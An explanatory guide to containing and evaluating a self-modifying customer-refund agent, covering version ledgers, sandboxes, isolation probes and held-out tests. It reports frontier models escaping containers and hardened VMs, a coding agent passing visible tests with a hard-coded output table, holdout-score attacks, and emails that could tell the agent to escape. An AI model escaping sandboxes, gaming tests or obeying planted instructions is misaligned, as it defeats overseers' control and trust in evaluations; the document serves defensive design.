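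Proofs about skill files face a more ordinary difficulty, which is that nobody can write "refunds the customers who are owed money" as a formula, or calculate what a large language model will do with a rewritten paragraph. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that such proofs are hard to obtain when a system learns from noisy results, and instead uses a statistical certificate, which gives a weaker guarantee. The proofs that could help the shop are about the boundary around the agent or the whole set of versions it can reach.

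### Two approved versions and one budget

The daily refund limit, which looks like the easiest thing to prove, can fail if the payment service keeps a separate total for each version of the agent. Suppose the optimiser produces two good candidates one night, one better with lost parcels and the other with damaged clothes, and the shop approves both. Each inherits its parent's limit of 2,000 euros a day, so together they can pay out 4,000.

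*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from a counterexample like this one, in which a budget of 100 units becomes 200. Permissions can combine in the same way. If one version is allowed to read customers' addresses and the other is allowed to email outsiders, the two together can leak the addresses, though neither could do so alone.

In their protocol, a ledger outside the agent records every version, its parent and the authority it holds. A broker, which is a checkpoint for every protected action, consults the ledger before letting the action through. For money, the rule is:

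spent so far + total left to all active versions ≤ original grant

The amount spent includes payments by retired versions. A grant never refills, so the shop would have to issue a new one each morning. Suppose the agent has refunded 1,400 of the day's 2,000 euros by noon.

If the shop replaces the agent at noon, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single transaction, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions able to pay. The new version gets at most the remaining 600 euros. If the shop forks the agent instead, the ledger retires the parent and divides the 600 euros between the children, perhaps 400 and 200. Zhu and Wang's prototype also doesn't let two active versions hold the same permission, so to run both children, the shop would have to split "issue refunds" into refunds for parcels and refunds for clothes.

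Revoking a version also blocks its descendants. Suppose the shop discovers on Thursday that a scammer's email got into Tuesday's skill files. Every version carries the identifiers of all its ancestors, so once the shop revokes Tuesday's version, the broker also refuses Wednesday's and Thursday's. It refuses even a copy that was switched off during the revocation and starts up a week later.

A rollback creates a new version, even if its files are identical to those of an earlier one. The new version needs fresh approval and gets only what is left of the current budget. If restoring old files also restored their old budget, anyone able to trigger a rollback could refill the budget. Rollback has received little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

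Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an action it has already completed. In tests reported in *ACRFence* (2026), software returned a coding agent to an earlier checkpoint after it had completed an action. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, and in none of ten runs without a restore. Zhu and Wang's protocol partly solves this problem. If the agent repeats a refund under the same request number, the broker returns the old receipt without paying again. If the agent creates a new number, as in an attack that *ACRFence* describes, the customer may be paid twice, though both payments count towards the limit.

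The shop should plan for revocations that block a rollback. If it has revoked Tuesday's version and then rolls back from Thursday's version to Monday's files, the broker will refuse the restored files, because they count as a child of Thursday's version, which descends from Tuesday's. The shop must first issue a new grant that doesn't depend on that line of descent.

Finally, a candidate can't certify itself, for the same reason that it must not control its own grader. Approval has to come from a party controlled separately from whoever proposed the change. If the agent starts three copies of itself as reviewers, their approvals don't count as independent, even if the copies have different names. Zhu and Wang prove that records under the candidate's control are never enough to activate it. The proof covers only where the approval came from, and an independent reviewer can still be wrong.

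### How far the proof and its tests go

The proofs depend on ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action passes through the broker. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which sets out a machine-checked contract for pausing and resuming agents, treats this kind of coverage as something to measure rather than assume. The ledger also needs a complete record of which version came from which. If Wednesday's version came from Tuesday's but someone registers it under a different parent, revoking Tuesday's won't stop it.

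Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. They sent each case through two command routes, and all 64 replays gave the expected answer. A separately written checker accepted the 64 records. It also rejected all 28 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified, even though they had recalculated the outer checksums to hide the changes.

The protocol was compared with simpler rules on the same cases. Checking each new version against its parent's limits gave the right answer in 29 of 32 cases. It missed the duplicated budget and two problems with inherited authority, the kind of failure the protocol is meant to prevent. Refusing every changed version was correct in the 18 cases that called for refusal, but it also blocked all 14 legitimate changes.

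These results show that the prototype follows its own rules in cases its designers thought of. They don't measure how often such failures happen in real companies. The prototype doesn't verify who is calling it, which a working system would have to do. Zhu and Wang also connected it to two public systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. There they made one scripted edit and confirmed that the broker then refused the old version, but they did not run the full self-improvement loop.

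### When the agent can still learn from its data

The agent also has to use past complaints to learn who is owed money. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when an agent that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably.

Whether a rule that fits past decisions will also work on new ones depends on how flexible the agent's possible rules are. One family of rules is "refund any claim below x euros", with one rule for each value of x. No rule in this family can refund a 40-euro claim and refuse a 20-euro one, so if one of them fits a thousand past claims well, it probably reflects a real pattern. Another family consists of lists of order numbers to refund. Some list will fit any set of past decisions perfectly, even decisions made by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the list will work for the next customer.

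Learning theorists call this flexibility "capacity". One common measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that a family of rules can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. It is 1 for the price rules, and infinite for the lists if their length is unlimited. By a classical result, learning comes with a guarantee, whatever the data look like, if and only if this number is finite. The guarantee is that with enough examples, the learner will very probably choose a rule almost as good as the best in the family.

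Wang and colleagues apply this result to the whole set of versions an agent can reach. Looking at one version at a time isn't enough, because a single list of order numbers is a fixed rule, and only the collection of all possible lists can fit anything. Their own example is a learner that sorts points using a polynomial and may raise its degree by one whenever that improves its score. Each step looks harmless, but without a limit on the degree, the learner can eventually fit any data. They see the same risk in a coding agent that keeps adding templates and memories until the visible tests pass.

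*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern to correcting an agent's mistakes. If an agent's capacity grows without limit, staff might correct twenty wrong refunds and still have no guarantee that the agent will apply what it learned to the twenty-first.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests:

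1. The measured error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new version belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here, ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that the shop should expect for any version in the family, at a chosen level of confidence, and τ is the real improvement it wants. Suppose ε is 3 percentage points, τ is 1 point, and the current version gets 20% of the validation complaints wrong. A candidate must get no more than 13% wrong. The current version's true error could be as low as 17% and the candidate's as high as 16%, but even in that case the candidate is better by one point.

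The capacity cap, K, is needed because ε depends on it. Up to a constant factor, ε is about √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With the cap, the shop can reuse the same validation set for many changes, provided it chose the family, the cap and the thresholds before seeing the results.

The rule also limits how many times the agent can change. If the true error starts at 20% and every accepted change removes at least one point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. An agent that rewrites itself every night could reach that limit in less than three weeks.

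As with Zhu and Wang's ledger, the agent must not be able to alter the gate. Wang and colleagues call this condition gate integrity and acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of protecting the gate itself.

### How well this fits language-model agents

The theorem assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source, but the shop's complaints change in December, and scammers adjust their stories to whatever the current version accepts. It also assumes a family of possible versions fixed in advance, but an agent that writes new tools keeps enlarging that family.

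Even where a capacity cap is possible, it may be too loose to help. Suppose the model is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input, and the agent may edit only one skill file of up to 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each. Sorting k cases in every possible way takes 2^k different rules, and there are only about 2^16,000 possible files, so the capacity is at most about 16,000. If we set the missing constant to one, keeping ε at 3 points with 95% confidence would take nearly 18 million validation complaints, compared with about 4,400 for the price rules.

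The agent may still be able to learn from a few hundred complaints, since Wang and colleagues note that modern models often do far better than such worst-case bounds predict. But the shop will have to show this by testing, because the theorem won't establish it at any realistic sample size. The paper contains no experiments, and Wang and colleagues say that finding usable capacity measures for agents that change several parts at once is a key open problem. The guarantee also covers only average error, so a version could pass both gates and still make a rare, very expensive mistake.

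Researchers have come closer to a usable proof for changes to a model's weights. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that accepts an update only if the new weights stay inside a region already verified as safe. In a test on an add-on of 147,456 weights for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate let through only 35% of the acceptable updates. Its guarantee against accepting unsafe ones depended on an estimate of how sharply the model's behaviour can change. A companion study, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), warns that such a guarantee covers only the domain tested, and that the study's own ten-prompt safety check for language models does not establish safety in production.

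### What a proof adds to the safety case

If Zhu and Wang's assumptions hold, the shop can claim that no sequence of rewrites, forks and rollbacks will let the agent pay out more than the day's grant. Testing could never establish this, because the number of possible sequences is unlimited. To rely on the proof, the shop has to support a short list of claims about its own systems. The table gives some of them, along with one assumption from the Two-Gate rule.

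| Assumption | How it could fail at the shop | Evidence the shop could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Every protected action passes the broker | Staff have an old web page for issuing store credit | A list of every route to money or credit, with an attempt to use each one from the agent's account |
| The ledger never loses a record of spending | Someone restores the ledger from last night's backup | A practice restore that keeps today's payments |
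| The ledger records every version's parent | An engineer registers a version by hand and leaves out its parent | A regular comparison of running versions with the ledger |
| Approval comes from a separate party | The reviewing model runs under the agent's own account | A check of who controls each approving account |
| New complaints resemble the validation set | Scammers learn what the new version accepts | Error rates on recent complaints |

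A single false assumption can void the claim. Suppose the agent writes a tool that uses the old web page and gives away 10,000 euros in store credit. The theorem is still correct, and payments through the broker are still within the limit, but the proof no longer supports the shop's claim that it could lose at most 2,000 euros a day. Restoring the ledger from a backup would be worse, because the agent could then spend the same money twice through the broker itself.

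The shop couldn't detect either failure from the proof. It has to recheck the assumptions whenever it changes its own systems, for example by adding a payment provider, even if the agent hasn't changed.

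## Isolation tests: what the agent's code can reach

The shop can isolate the agent's code by limiting the files, network addresses and credentials it can use, so that it can't reach routes such as the old store-credit page. The shop can then test whether those limits hold.

The refund agent needs two different sandboxes. It has to reach the payment service and the order database during the day. The nightly rewriting job only has to read the day's conversations, call the model and write new files. It can test new wrappers on a mock payment service, so it never needs the real one.

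### Levels of isolation

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls a machine's files, memory and devices, so code that takes over the kernel controls the machine. The first four rows of the table are ordered roughly from weaker to stronger isolation, and the shop can add a separate account or network to any of them.

| Level | What it separates | What the agent's code still shares |
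|---|---|---|
| Separate working copy, such as a branch in a version-control system | The agent's edits from the files that production uses | The machine, the user account, the network and any credentials stored there |
| Container | The files, processes and connections that a program can see | The host machine's kernel |
| User-space kernel | The program from direct contact with the host's kernel | The host's kernel, which it now reaches through a filter |
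| Lightweight virtual machine | A small operating system with its own kernel | The hardware, and the software that runs the virtual machine |
| Separate account or network | The credentials and services that the code can use | Any service both sides may contact, and the staff who administer both |

A separate working copy keeps unfinished edits out of production. Shah and Kathrotia report that some self-improving systems confine an optimiser's edits to one branch. A program started from that branch can still open any file its user account can open. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that confines a single program using ordinary Linux features, without administrator rights. The tool can also hold back the program's file changes so the operator can preview them before keeping or discarding them.

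All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. gVisor, a user-space kernel, intercepts a container's requests before they reach the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20 to 40 percent on sequential file reads. This would hardly slow an agent that already waits between half a second and three seconds for each answer from its model.

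Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' code, gives each job its own virtual machine and starts it in a few hundred milliseconds. To reach the host, a hostile program would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) makes this argument for virtual machines but warns that security also depends on how well each product implements the design, so the shop can't use the table to choose a product.

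The shop also has to decide where to run the supervisor, the program that checks the agent's requests. If the two share a machine, an agent that takes over the machine can switch its supervisor off. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor keeps apart from each other and from the host. The supervisor's machine handles all the agent's file and network requests, holds the credentials and writes the log. In the prototype, file access and short messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. A small shop that doesn't want special hardware can still keep its supervisor and logs on a different machine from the agent.

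### Network, files, credentials and resources

Default-deny networking blocks every connection that isn't on an approved list. Microsoft now uses it for its agent. OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. ThaiCERT's July 2026 advisory, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, also recommends limiting outgoing connections to what is necessary. The shop's nightly job needs only one outside address, its model supplier's.

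A read-only mount lets code in the sandbox read a folder but not change it. This suits the day's conversations, which the nightly job only needs to read. Read-only access would still let a thief steal the payment credentials, so the shop should leave those out of the sandbox altogether.

During the day, the agent uses short-lived handles that each cover a single refund, which limits the damage if one is stolen. At night, it needs no credential for any system that holds money. Limits on time, memory and spending stop a job that is stuck in a loop and restrict how long a job can try to escape isolation.

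### The kernel and the genome

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that works on problems in mathematics, computing and hardware design and can rewrite parts of itself. The system consists of a "genome", which the agent may edit, and a "kernel", which it can never write to. This kernel is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

The genome holds the prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure for proposing further edits. The kernel holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the archive of versions, the spending limits and the gate that accepts or rejects edits. Ganesan's rule is to put anything the agent might have a legitimate reason to change in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own score in the kernel.

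An edit goes through these steps:

1. A "meta agent" reads the records of recent runs and proposes one edit, along with its evidence and the improvements it predicts.
2. The kernel checks that the edit touches only genome files, and no more than 12 of them, and that every protected file is still identical byte for byte.
3. The kernel runs the edited version on test tasks and compares its scores and cost with those of the current version.
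4. The kernel activates an edit that passes, unless the gain is above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person has to review a gain that large.

Suppose the shop adopted this design, and one night's candidate added an excellent new skill for lost parcels but also raised the refund limit from 50 to 500 euros. The extra zero adds only one byte, but it changes a protected file, so the kernel would reject the whole candidate before testing it, however good the new skill was.

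Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the check examines a file's text and not its behaviour. As a result, the kernel also rejects harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a protected file. The check can also miss harmful changes. If the protected refund program reads its limit from a settings file that the agent is allowed to edit, the agent can raise the limit without changing the program. The shop therefore has to protect everything its protected files depend on.

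The Infinity Machine runs its scorers in a separate sandbox. A solution may be a program, so scoring it can mean running code the agent wrote. If the scorer ran in the agent's own sandbox, a process the agent had left running or a library it had altered could affect the result. Running the agent's code next to the kernel would be worse, because the code might reach the hidden data. The kernel also records the agent's tool calls itself rather than relying on the agent's account.

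Ganesan's containers have a read-only root file system and, by default, no network. Credentials, scorers and hidden data are never mounted in them. A spending cap, $4 per run by default, stops the agent at its next model call, so a run can exceed the cap by the price of one call.

This design is worth copying, but there is little evidence that it withstands an agent's attempts to get round it. In six days of work, only one edit the system wrote for itself reached the gate, which rejected it for costing twice as much as the current version. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but didn't search the records systematically for one. Ganesan also repaired and changed the kernel by hand, with help from an AI coding assistant. A team that works this way should review those changes as carefully as the agent's own, or model-written code could get into the protected part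 with an engineer's approval.

### A wider editable area in Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change more of itself. One program contains both the agent that does the work and the agent that improves it, and this program may rewrite its own prompts, tools, memory, control flow and method of self-improvement. The evaluator, the test data, the underlying model and the number of rounds stay fixed. The rule that decides which versions to build on also stays fixed in the main experiments.

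The safeguards resemble Ganesan's. The agent's code runs in containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time, memory and computing power, and no general internet access. People oversee the experiments, and the logs are public. The agent can still download software packages from a mirror, a local copy of public package collections. A company that makes an exception like this should include it in its isolation tests, because it is a deliberate gap in the isolation.

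The shop would need to be stricter than the Hyperagents experiment in two respects. In the experiment, any new version that runs can join the archive and become the parent of later ones, which is reasonable because no version serves customers. The refund agent does, so it needs a gate like the Infinity Machine's between an edit and its use. A hyperagent can also edit its own logging, so the shop would need a second log that the agent can't reach. Zhang and colleagues warn that their safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as such systems grow more capable.

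### Writing the test

An isolation test consists of a list of things that must be unreachable and an automated probe for each. A probe is a small program that runs under the agent's own account and tries to reach one of those things. It should run in the production sandbox itself, because a copy may have different settings. The agent must not be able to edit the probes or their results.

Each probe also needs a matching action that should succeed. If the network is down, every forbidden connection will fail and the test will appear to pass. The shop could start with these five checks:

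1. Payment credentials. The shop places a dummy key wherever the daytime system keeps its real ones, and a probe in the nightly job looks for it in files, settings and the service that issues credentials. The check passes if the probe finds nothing but can read the day's conversations.
2. Outgoing connections. A probe in the nightly job tries to contact the payment service, the store-credit page and an outside server that the shop owns. All three attempts must fail, and a call to the model supplier must succeed.
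3. Protected files. A probe tries to add one byte to the refund limit, the grading script and the log. The writes must fail, the three files must be unchanged afterwards, and a write to a skill file must succeed.
4. Test complaints. The shop puts a unique marker phrase in the complaints it keeps for testing, and a probe searches everything the nightly job can read. It must not find the phrase there, though it must find a different marker in a file the job is allowed to see.
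5. Other customers. While handling a case for one dummy customer, the daytime agent's account requests another dummy customer's order. The database must refuse that request and return the first customer's own order.

The shop should repeat all five checks after any change to the tools, the sandbox settings or the host machine. The refund agent rewrites its tool wrappers every night, so the checks have to run every night before the new version goes live.

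These checks cover only the routes that someone thought to test. Settings also change between tests, for example when an engineer opens a connection to fix a fault and forgets to close it. Even specialists make such mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reports two incidents in which outside testers' configurations helped models act beyond the intended boundaries. An alert on every settings change would help engineers notice such an opening sooner.

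### How well sandboxes contain current models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has built a benchmark of 18 container setups with deliberate weaknesses. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still can't reach any real system. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from March 2026, reports that advanced models told to try could reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes. The largest models also succeeded in some harder cases. None solved the hardest, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

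*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, the paper on the same benchmark, reports that the models escaped where the researchers had added vulnerabilities, so the results don't show that a carefully configured container fails. Every successful escape used a weakness that was already public, which is a strong reason to install updates promptly. Models escaped more often when they could use more tokens, so the shop's spending cap is also a modest security measure.

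AISI's findings on the hardest cases are probably too optimistic for newer models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own containment, and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Fixing one weakness may not be enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after an earlier failure were insufficient.

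Those were severe tests, using a great deal of computing power and models that may not yet have completed their safety training. The refund agent runs on a released model, and nobody at the shop has asked it to escape. But it writes code after reading emails from strangers, and those emails could tell it to escape. A lightweight virtual machine with a closed network, on a host that holds nothing valuable, seems a sensible minimum for running that code.

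### Harm without an escape

The daytime agent needs access to the payment service to do its job, so no sandbox can prevent it from refunding the wrong customer. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude the misuse of authorised services from their design's guarantees.

The nightly job has no access to money, and its only legitimate way out of the sandbox is through the files it writes for the next day. *Tracekit Box* controls which changes may leave, file by file. That would keep the job from sending out an altered payment program, but a skill file with an instruction to refund anyone who threatens a bad review would still get through unless someone had also tested what the agent does after reading it.

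## Held-out tests: measuring improvement on tasks the agent has not seen

The shop can test how a rewritten skill file changes the agent's decisions by running the agent with the new file on old complaints whose right answers the shop knows. It has to use complaints the optimiser hasn't learned from, because a skill file could get all the others right just by listing their answers.

### Three sets of complaints

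Suppose the staff go back over 1,000 complaints and agree on what the agent should have done in each. The shop might divide them like this:

| Set | What the optimiser can read | What it gets back from a test | What the set is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, 600 complaints | The complaints, the right answers and full records of the agent's runs | Everything | Finding faults and writing changes |
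| Validation, 200 complaints | Nothing | One score per candidate | Choosing among candidates |
| Holdout, 200 complaints | Nothing | Pass or fail at most | Deciding whether the chosen candidate is really better |

The validation set can't replace the holdout, because the optimiser keeps whichever candidate scores best on it. The best of ten scores is usually partly luck, so the chosen candidate's validation score tends to be too high.

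Related complaints belong in the same set. One customer may write four times about the same parcel, and a scammer may send the same story from six addresses. If the shop assigned each email to a set at random, it would test the agent on cases almost identical to ones it had already seen.

Shah and Kathrotia's validation step also requires the changed code to have run during the test. Otherwise, a new wrapper that no test complaint triggers could pass on a lucky score and stay in the system untested until a real customer triggers it.

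### The firewall around the holdout

Tangle expresses the eval boundary as a formula in which the candidate's access and the evaluator's secrets have nothing in common. The shop can't follow this exactly, because a candidate has to read a holdout complaint to answer it, but it can stop the candidate from keeping anything it reads or writes during the test. A separate evaluation service holds the complaints and answers. It starts the candidate in a fresh sandbox, gives it one complaint, records the decision, and deletes the sandbox along with any notes the candidate made.

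The service must also keep its records where the nightly job can't open them. That job learns from the day's conversations, so if the service saved its test conversations in the usual folder, the job would learn from the holdout that night.

Ganesan gives the agents in the Infinity Machine only a public score and keeps a private score for the final result. In one task, a search for planets in telescope data, the private score is based on later observations. The shop could do the same by holding out its most recent complaints, which would also test the agent on current scams.

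A log should record every use of the holdout, including the date, the version tested, who requested the test, and the result returned. People can also carry information across the firewall. After each session, Ganesan updated the agents' task notes with a table of what had already been measured, which was the main way information passed from one session to the next. If an engineer at the shop put holdout results in such a table, the optimiser would learn from them without accessing a protected file.

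### Canaries, overlaps and old answers

The marker phrase from the isolation test is a canary string, a random string that appears nowhere else. The shop should also search for it in the nightly job's output, including prompts, skill files and stored lessons. If the string turns up, something has copied a holdout file.

A search that doesn't find the random string is weak evidence against a leak, because an agent that summarised a complaint would leave the string out. The shop can also plant a false answer. It invents a complaint whose correct refund is 31.47 euros, enters 37.41 in the answer key, and leaves the complaint out of the score. A candidate that proposes 37.41 has very probably seen the key.

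A simple program can check for overlap by flagging any run of eight or more words that appears in both a skill file and a holdout complaint, ignoring stock phrases such as the shop's greeting. A language model can check for paraphrases, though it will raise more false alarms.

The shop can't search its supplier's training data to check whether the model has already seen the test tasks. OpenAI had a similar worry about a security benchmark on which its Astra model scored 100%, so it built a new test from 20 serious software flaws that had become public more recently. A private archive of complaints is less likely to be in the training data than a famous benchmark, as long as the supplier doesn't train on what the shop sends it.

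The systems around a task can also contain old answers. Software teams keep every past version of their code, so a repository may contain the later repair of the fault that the agent must fix in a test. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, found agents reading such repairs in the project history. The remedy is to give the candidate only the files as they stood at the time of the original task, without the history. Likewise, if the shop tests the agent on a complaint from March using today's order database, the order will already show the refund that the staff gave in April.

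### Checking that the real system was running

Programmers often use stubs, which are stand-ins that return a fixed reply, and sometimes forget to remove them. A payment stub that always returns "refund successful" would make a broken refund tool look perfect, and an expired login would make a good candidate look useless. Tangle lists both among the ways an evaluation can mislead, and treats a score from a stub as evidence about the test setup, not the agent.

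The holdout test can't use the live payment service, because that would pay out real money. The shop needs a test copy that runs the same code and enforces the same limits. A few minutes before each test, the evaluation service can create an order with a random reference and check that the agent can look it up. A stub with canned responses couldn't return that order. The evaluation service can also request a refund of 50.01 euros without approval and confirm that the test copy refuses it. Afterwards, it can compare the number of model calls in its own log with the supplier's usage record.

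The supplier may also have changed the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on easy questions, left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had already begun redirecting requests for it to a newer model. A team that didn't notice such a change might test its incumbent agent on one model and its candidate on another, and credit the difference to a skill file.

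### How a holdout wears out

Suppose the shop sets its pass mark so that a candidate with no real gain would pass only 2.5% of the time, by luck. If it tests 20 such candidates, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

With one candidate a night, that takes less than three weeks. After 90 nights, the chance is about 90%. Similar candidates tend to pass or fail together, which lowers these figures somewhat, but the shop would still be unwise to rely on the first pass.

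If the shop knows it will test 20 candidates, it can divide the 2.5% among them and require each to pass at the 0.125% level. It then needs nearly twice as many complaints to have an 80% chance of detecting the same real gain. The correction depends on knowing how many candidates the shop tested, which is one reason to log every test.

The problem gets worse when the optimiser sees exact scores and uses them to write the next candidate. For example, a holdout set might contain 100 complaints, each with the right answer "refund" or "refuse". The optimiser submits 101 candidates that follow meaningless rules, such as refunding whenever the email has an even number of letters. Each gets about half the answers right. The optimiser then reverses every rule that scored below 50 and builds a candidate that follows the majority vote of the resulting 101 rules. On average, this candidate will get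 about 79 of the 100 holdout complaints right, even though the optimiser has never read any of them, but it will get only half of new complaints right.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. An ordinary optimiser does something similar, though less efficiently and not by design, whenever it keeps an edit because the holdout score went up.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

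Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, was designed for public competitions in which teams submit many entries against the same hidden data. At the shop, it would work like this:

1. The shop chooses a step, say 5 percentage points, and records the incumbent's holdout score, say 80%, as the best so far.
2. It tests a candidate and keeps the exact score secret.
3. If the score beats the best so far by more than the step, the shop rounds it to the nearest multiple of 5 and announces it as the new best.
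4. Otherwise, the shop announces the old best again.

Candidates that score 83% and 50% both get the answer "80", while one that scores 86.5% gets "85". All 101 meaningless rules would get the same answer, so the optimiser could not identify which ones to reverse. The best score can rise at most four times between 80% and 100%, which limits how much the optimiser can learn about the holdout.

This protection requires more complaints. Up to constant factors, the shop would need about ln(k)/ε² complaints to measure all k candidates to within ε if it fixed them in advance. When candidates depend on earlier results, the Ladder's guarantee requires about ln(kn)/ε³, where n is the number of complaints. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many complaints instead of four. The Ladder also doesn't report small gains, so an optimiser that improved the agent by one point a night would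 get no sign of progress for days.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in the same year, compares each candidate's score on the development set with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the optimiser gets back only the development score, which it already had. If they are far apart, the optimiser has probably overfitted, meaning it has fitted the development tasks too closely to do as well on others. The optimiser then gets the holdout score with random noise added, and the shop deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the shop has to replace the holdout.

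The number of complaints needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, but roughly with the square root of the budget, so four times the budget requires about twice as many complaints. This suits an optimiser that rarely overfits, but one that overfits every week would soon use up the budget.

The shop's 200 complaints are far too few for either guarantee. Even a single test on them has a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the agent gets 80% right. But unlike most benchmark designers, the shop has a steady supply of new cases. It can test each version on complaints that arrived after the optimiser finished writing it, then move those complaints to the development set. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses this order in its experiments, scoring each task before the agent learns from it.

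This would slow the shop down. If the staff can agree on the right answers to 50 complaints a week, a fresh holdout of 200 takes four weeks to build. The agent could still write new versions every night, but the shop could properly test only one version a month.

### Whether gains carry over to new tasks

Self-improving harnesses overfit. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, had two optimisers each rewrite the harness around Claude Opus 4.8 using 120 legal tasks. One could make any change that raised its score, while the other, RRSI, worked under restrictions. The researchers then tested the rewritten harnesses on 40 other legal tasks from the same benchmark and on three different benchmarks of professional work.

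| Harness | 120 legal tasks used for the search | 40 unseen legal tasks | Three other benchmarks, average | Million tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on the tasks it used and 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while more than doubling token use. It also gained 2 points on the unseen legal tasks, but there were only 40 of them, so that could be noise. This harness might therefore have passed a held-out test drawn from the same source. That would be fine for a firm that does only this kind of legal work. The shop's complaints change over the year, so the shop should also keep a separate test set of unusual complaints.

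RRSI's restrictions are simple enough to copy. Before any test, a language model reads each proposed edit and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The number of changes allowed in one edit shrinks as the search goes on, which makes it easier to tell what caused a gain. An edit that raises costs must bring a matching improvement, and parts that stop helping become candidates for deletion.

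RRSI also compares each new score with the best one so far, minus an allowance for noise. Ganesan's gate tolerates a drop of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a company always compared a candidate with the version just before it, ten such drops in a row could lower the score by 0.3 while every version passed the gate.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no average gain on unseen tasks. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, into 45 for development, 10 for validation and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the original and evolved harnesses both solved 63.2% of the final tasks. One model gained 1.2 percentage points, one stayed the same, and one lost 1.4. Each final task is worth about 3 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.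 Ten validation tasks are also too few to choose the best version reliably.

The other comparison used the full benchmark, with no tests available to guide the agent. Running the original harness five times on each task and having the model pick its own best answer raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while an evolved harness with the same budget got 67.4%. Before adopting self-modification, the shop could check whether having the agent try each complaint a few times works as well.

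Zhang, Li and Wang similarly found that, on streams of new tasks, an agent that only kept notes of limited length was at least as accurate as three elaborate self-improvement methods, including RRSI, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens in total. Most of the computation those methods used for self-improvement went to testing candidate changes.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where changing the harness during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent adapted to each game separately and could keep its best score, whereas a customer-service agent can't repeat a conversation with a customer and keep the best result. *The Trinity* (2026) is better evidence that gains can carry over to new tasks. After a large first improvement, its agents gained another 9.4 points on the benchmarks they trained on and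 6.4 on benchmarks they hadn't seen. They trained on 28 benchmarks, while each RRSI harness had only one, which may partly explain why their gains carried over. If so, the shop should include as many kinds of complaint as it can in the development set.

### When visible tests pass and hidden ones fail

A coding agent can also overfit to the tests for a single program, as the refund agent might when it rewrites its own tools. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, all of which the written instructions required.

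Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a 2,900-line table of ready-made outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program chose it because its visible score was higher.

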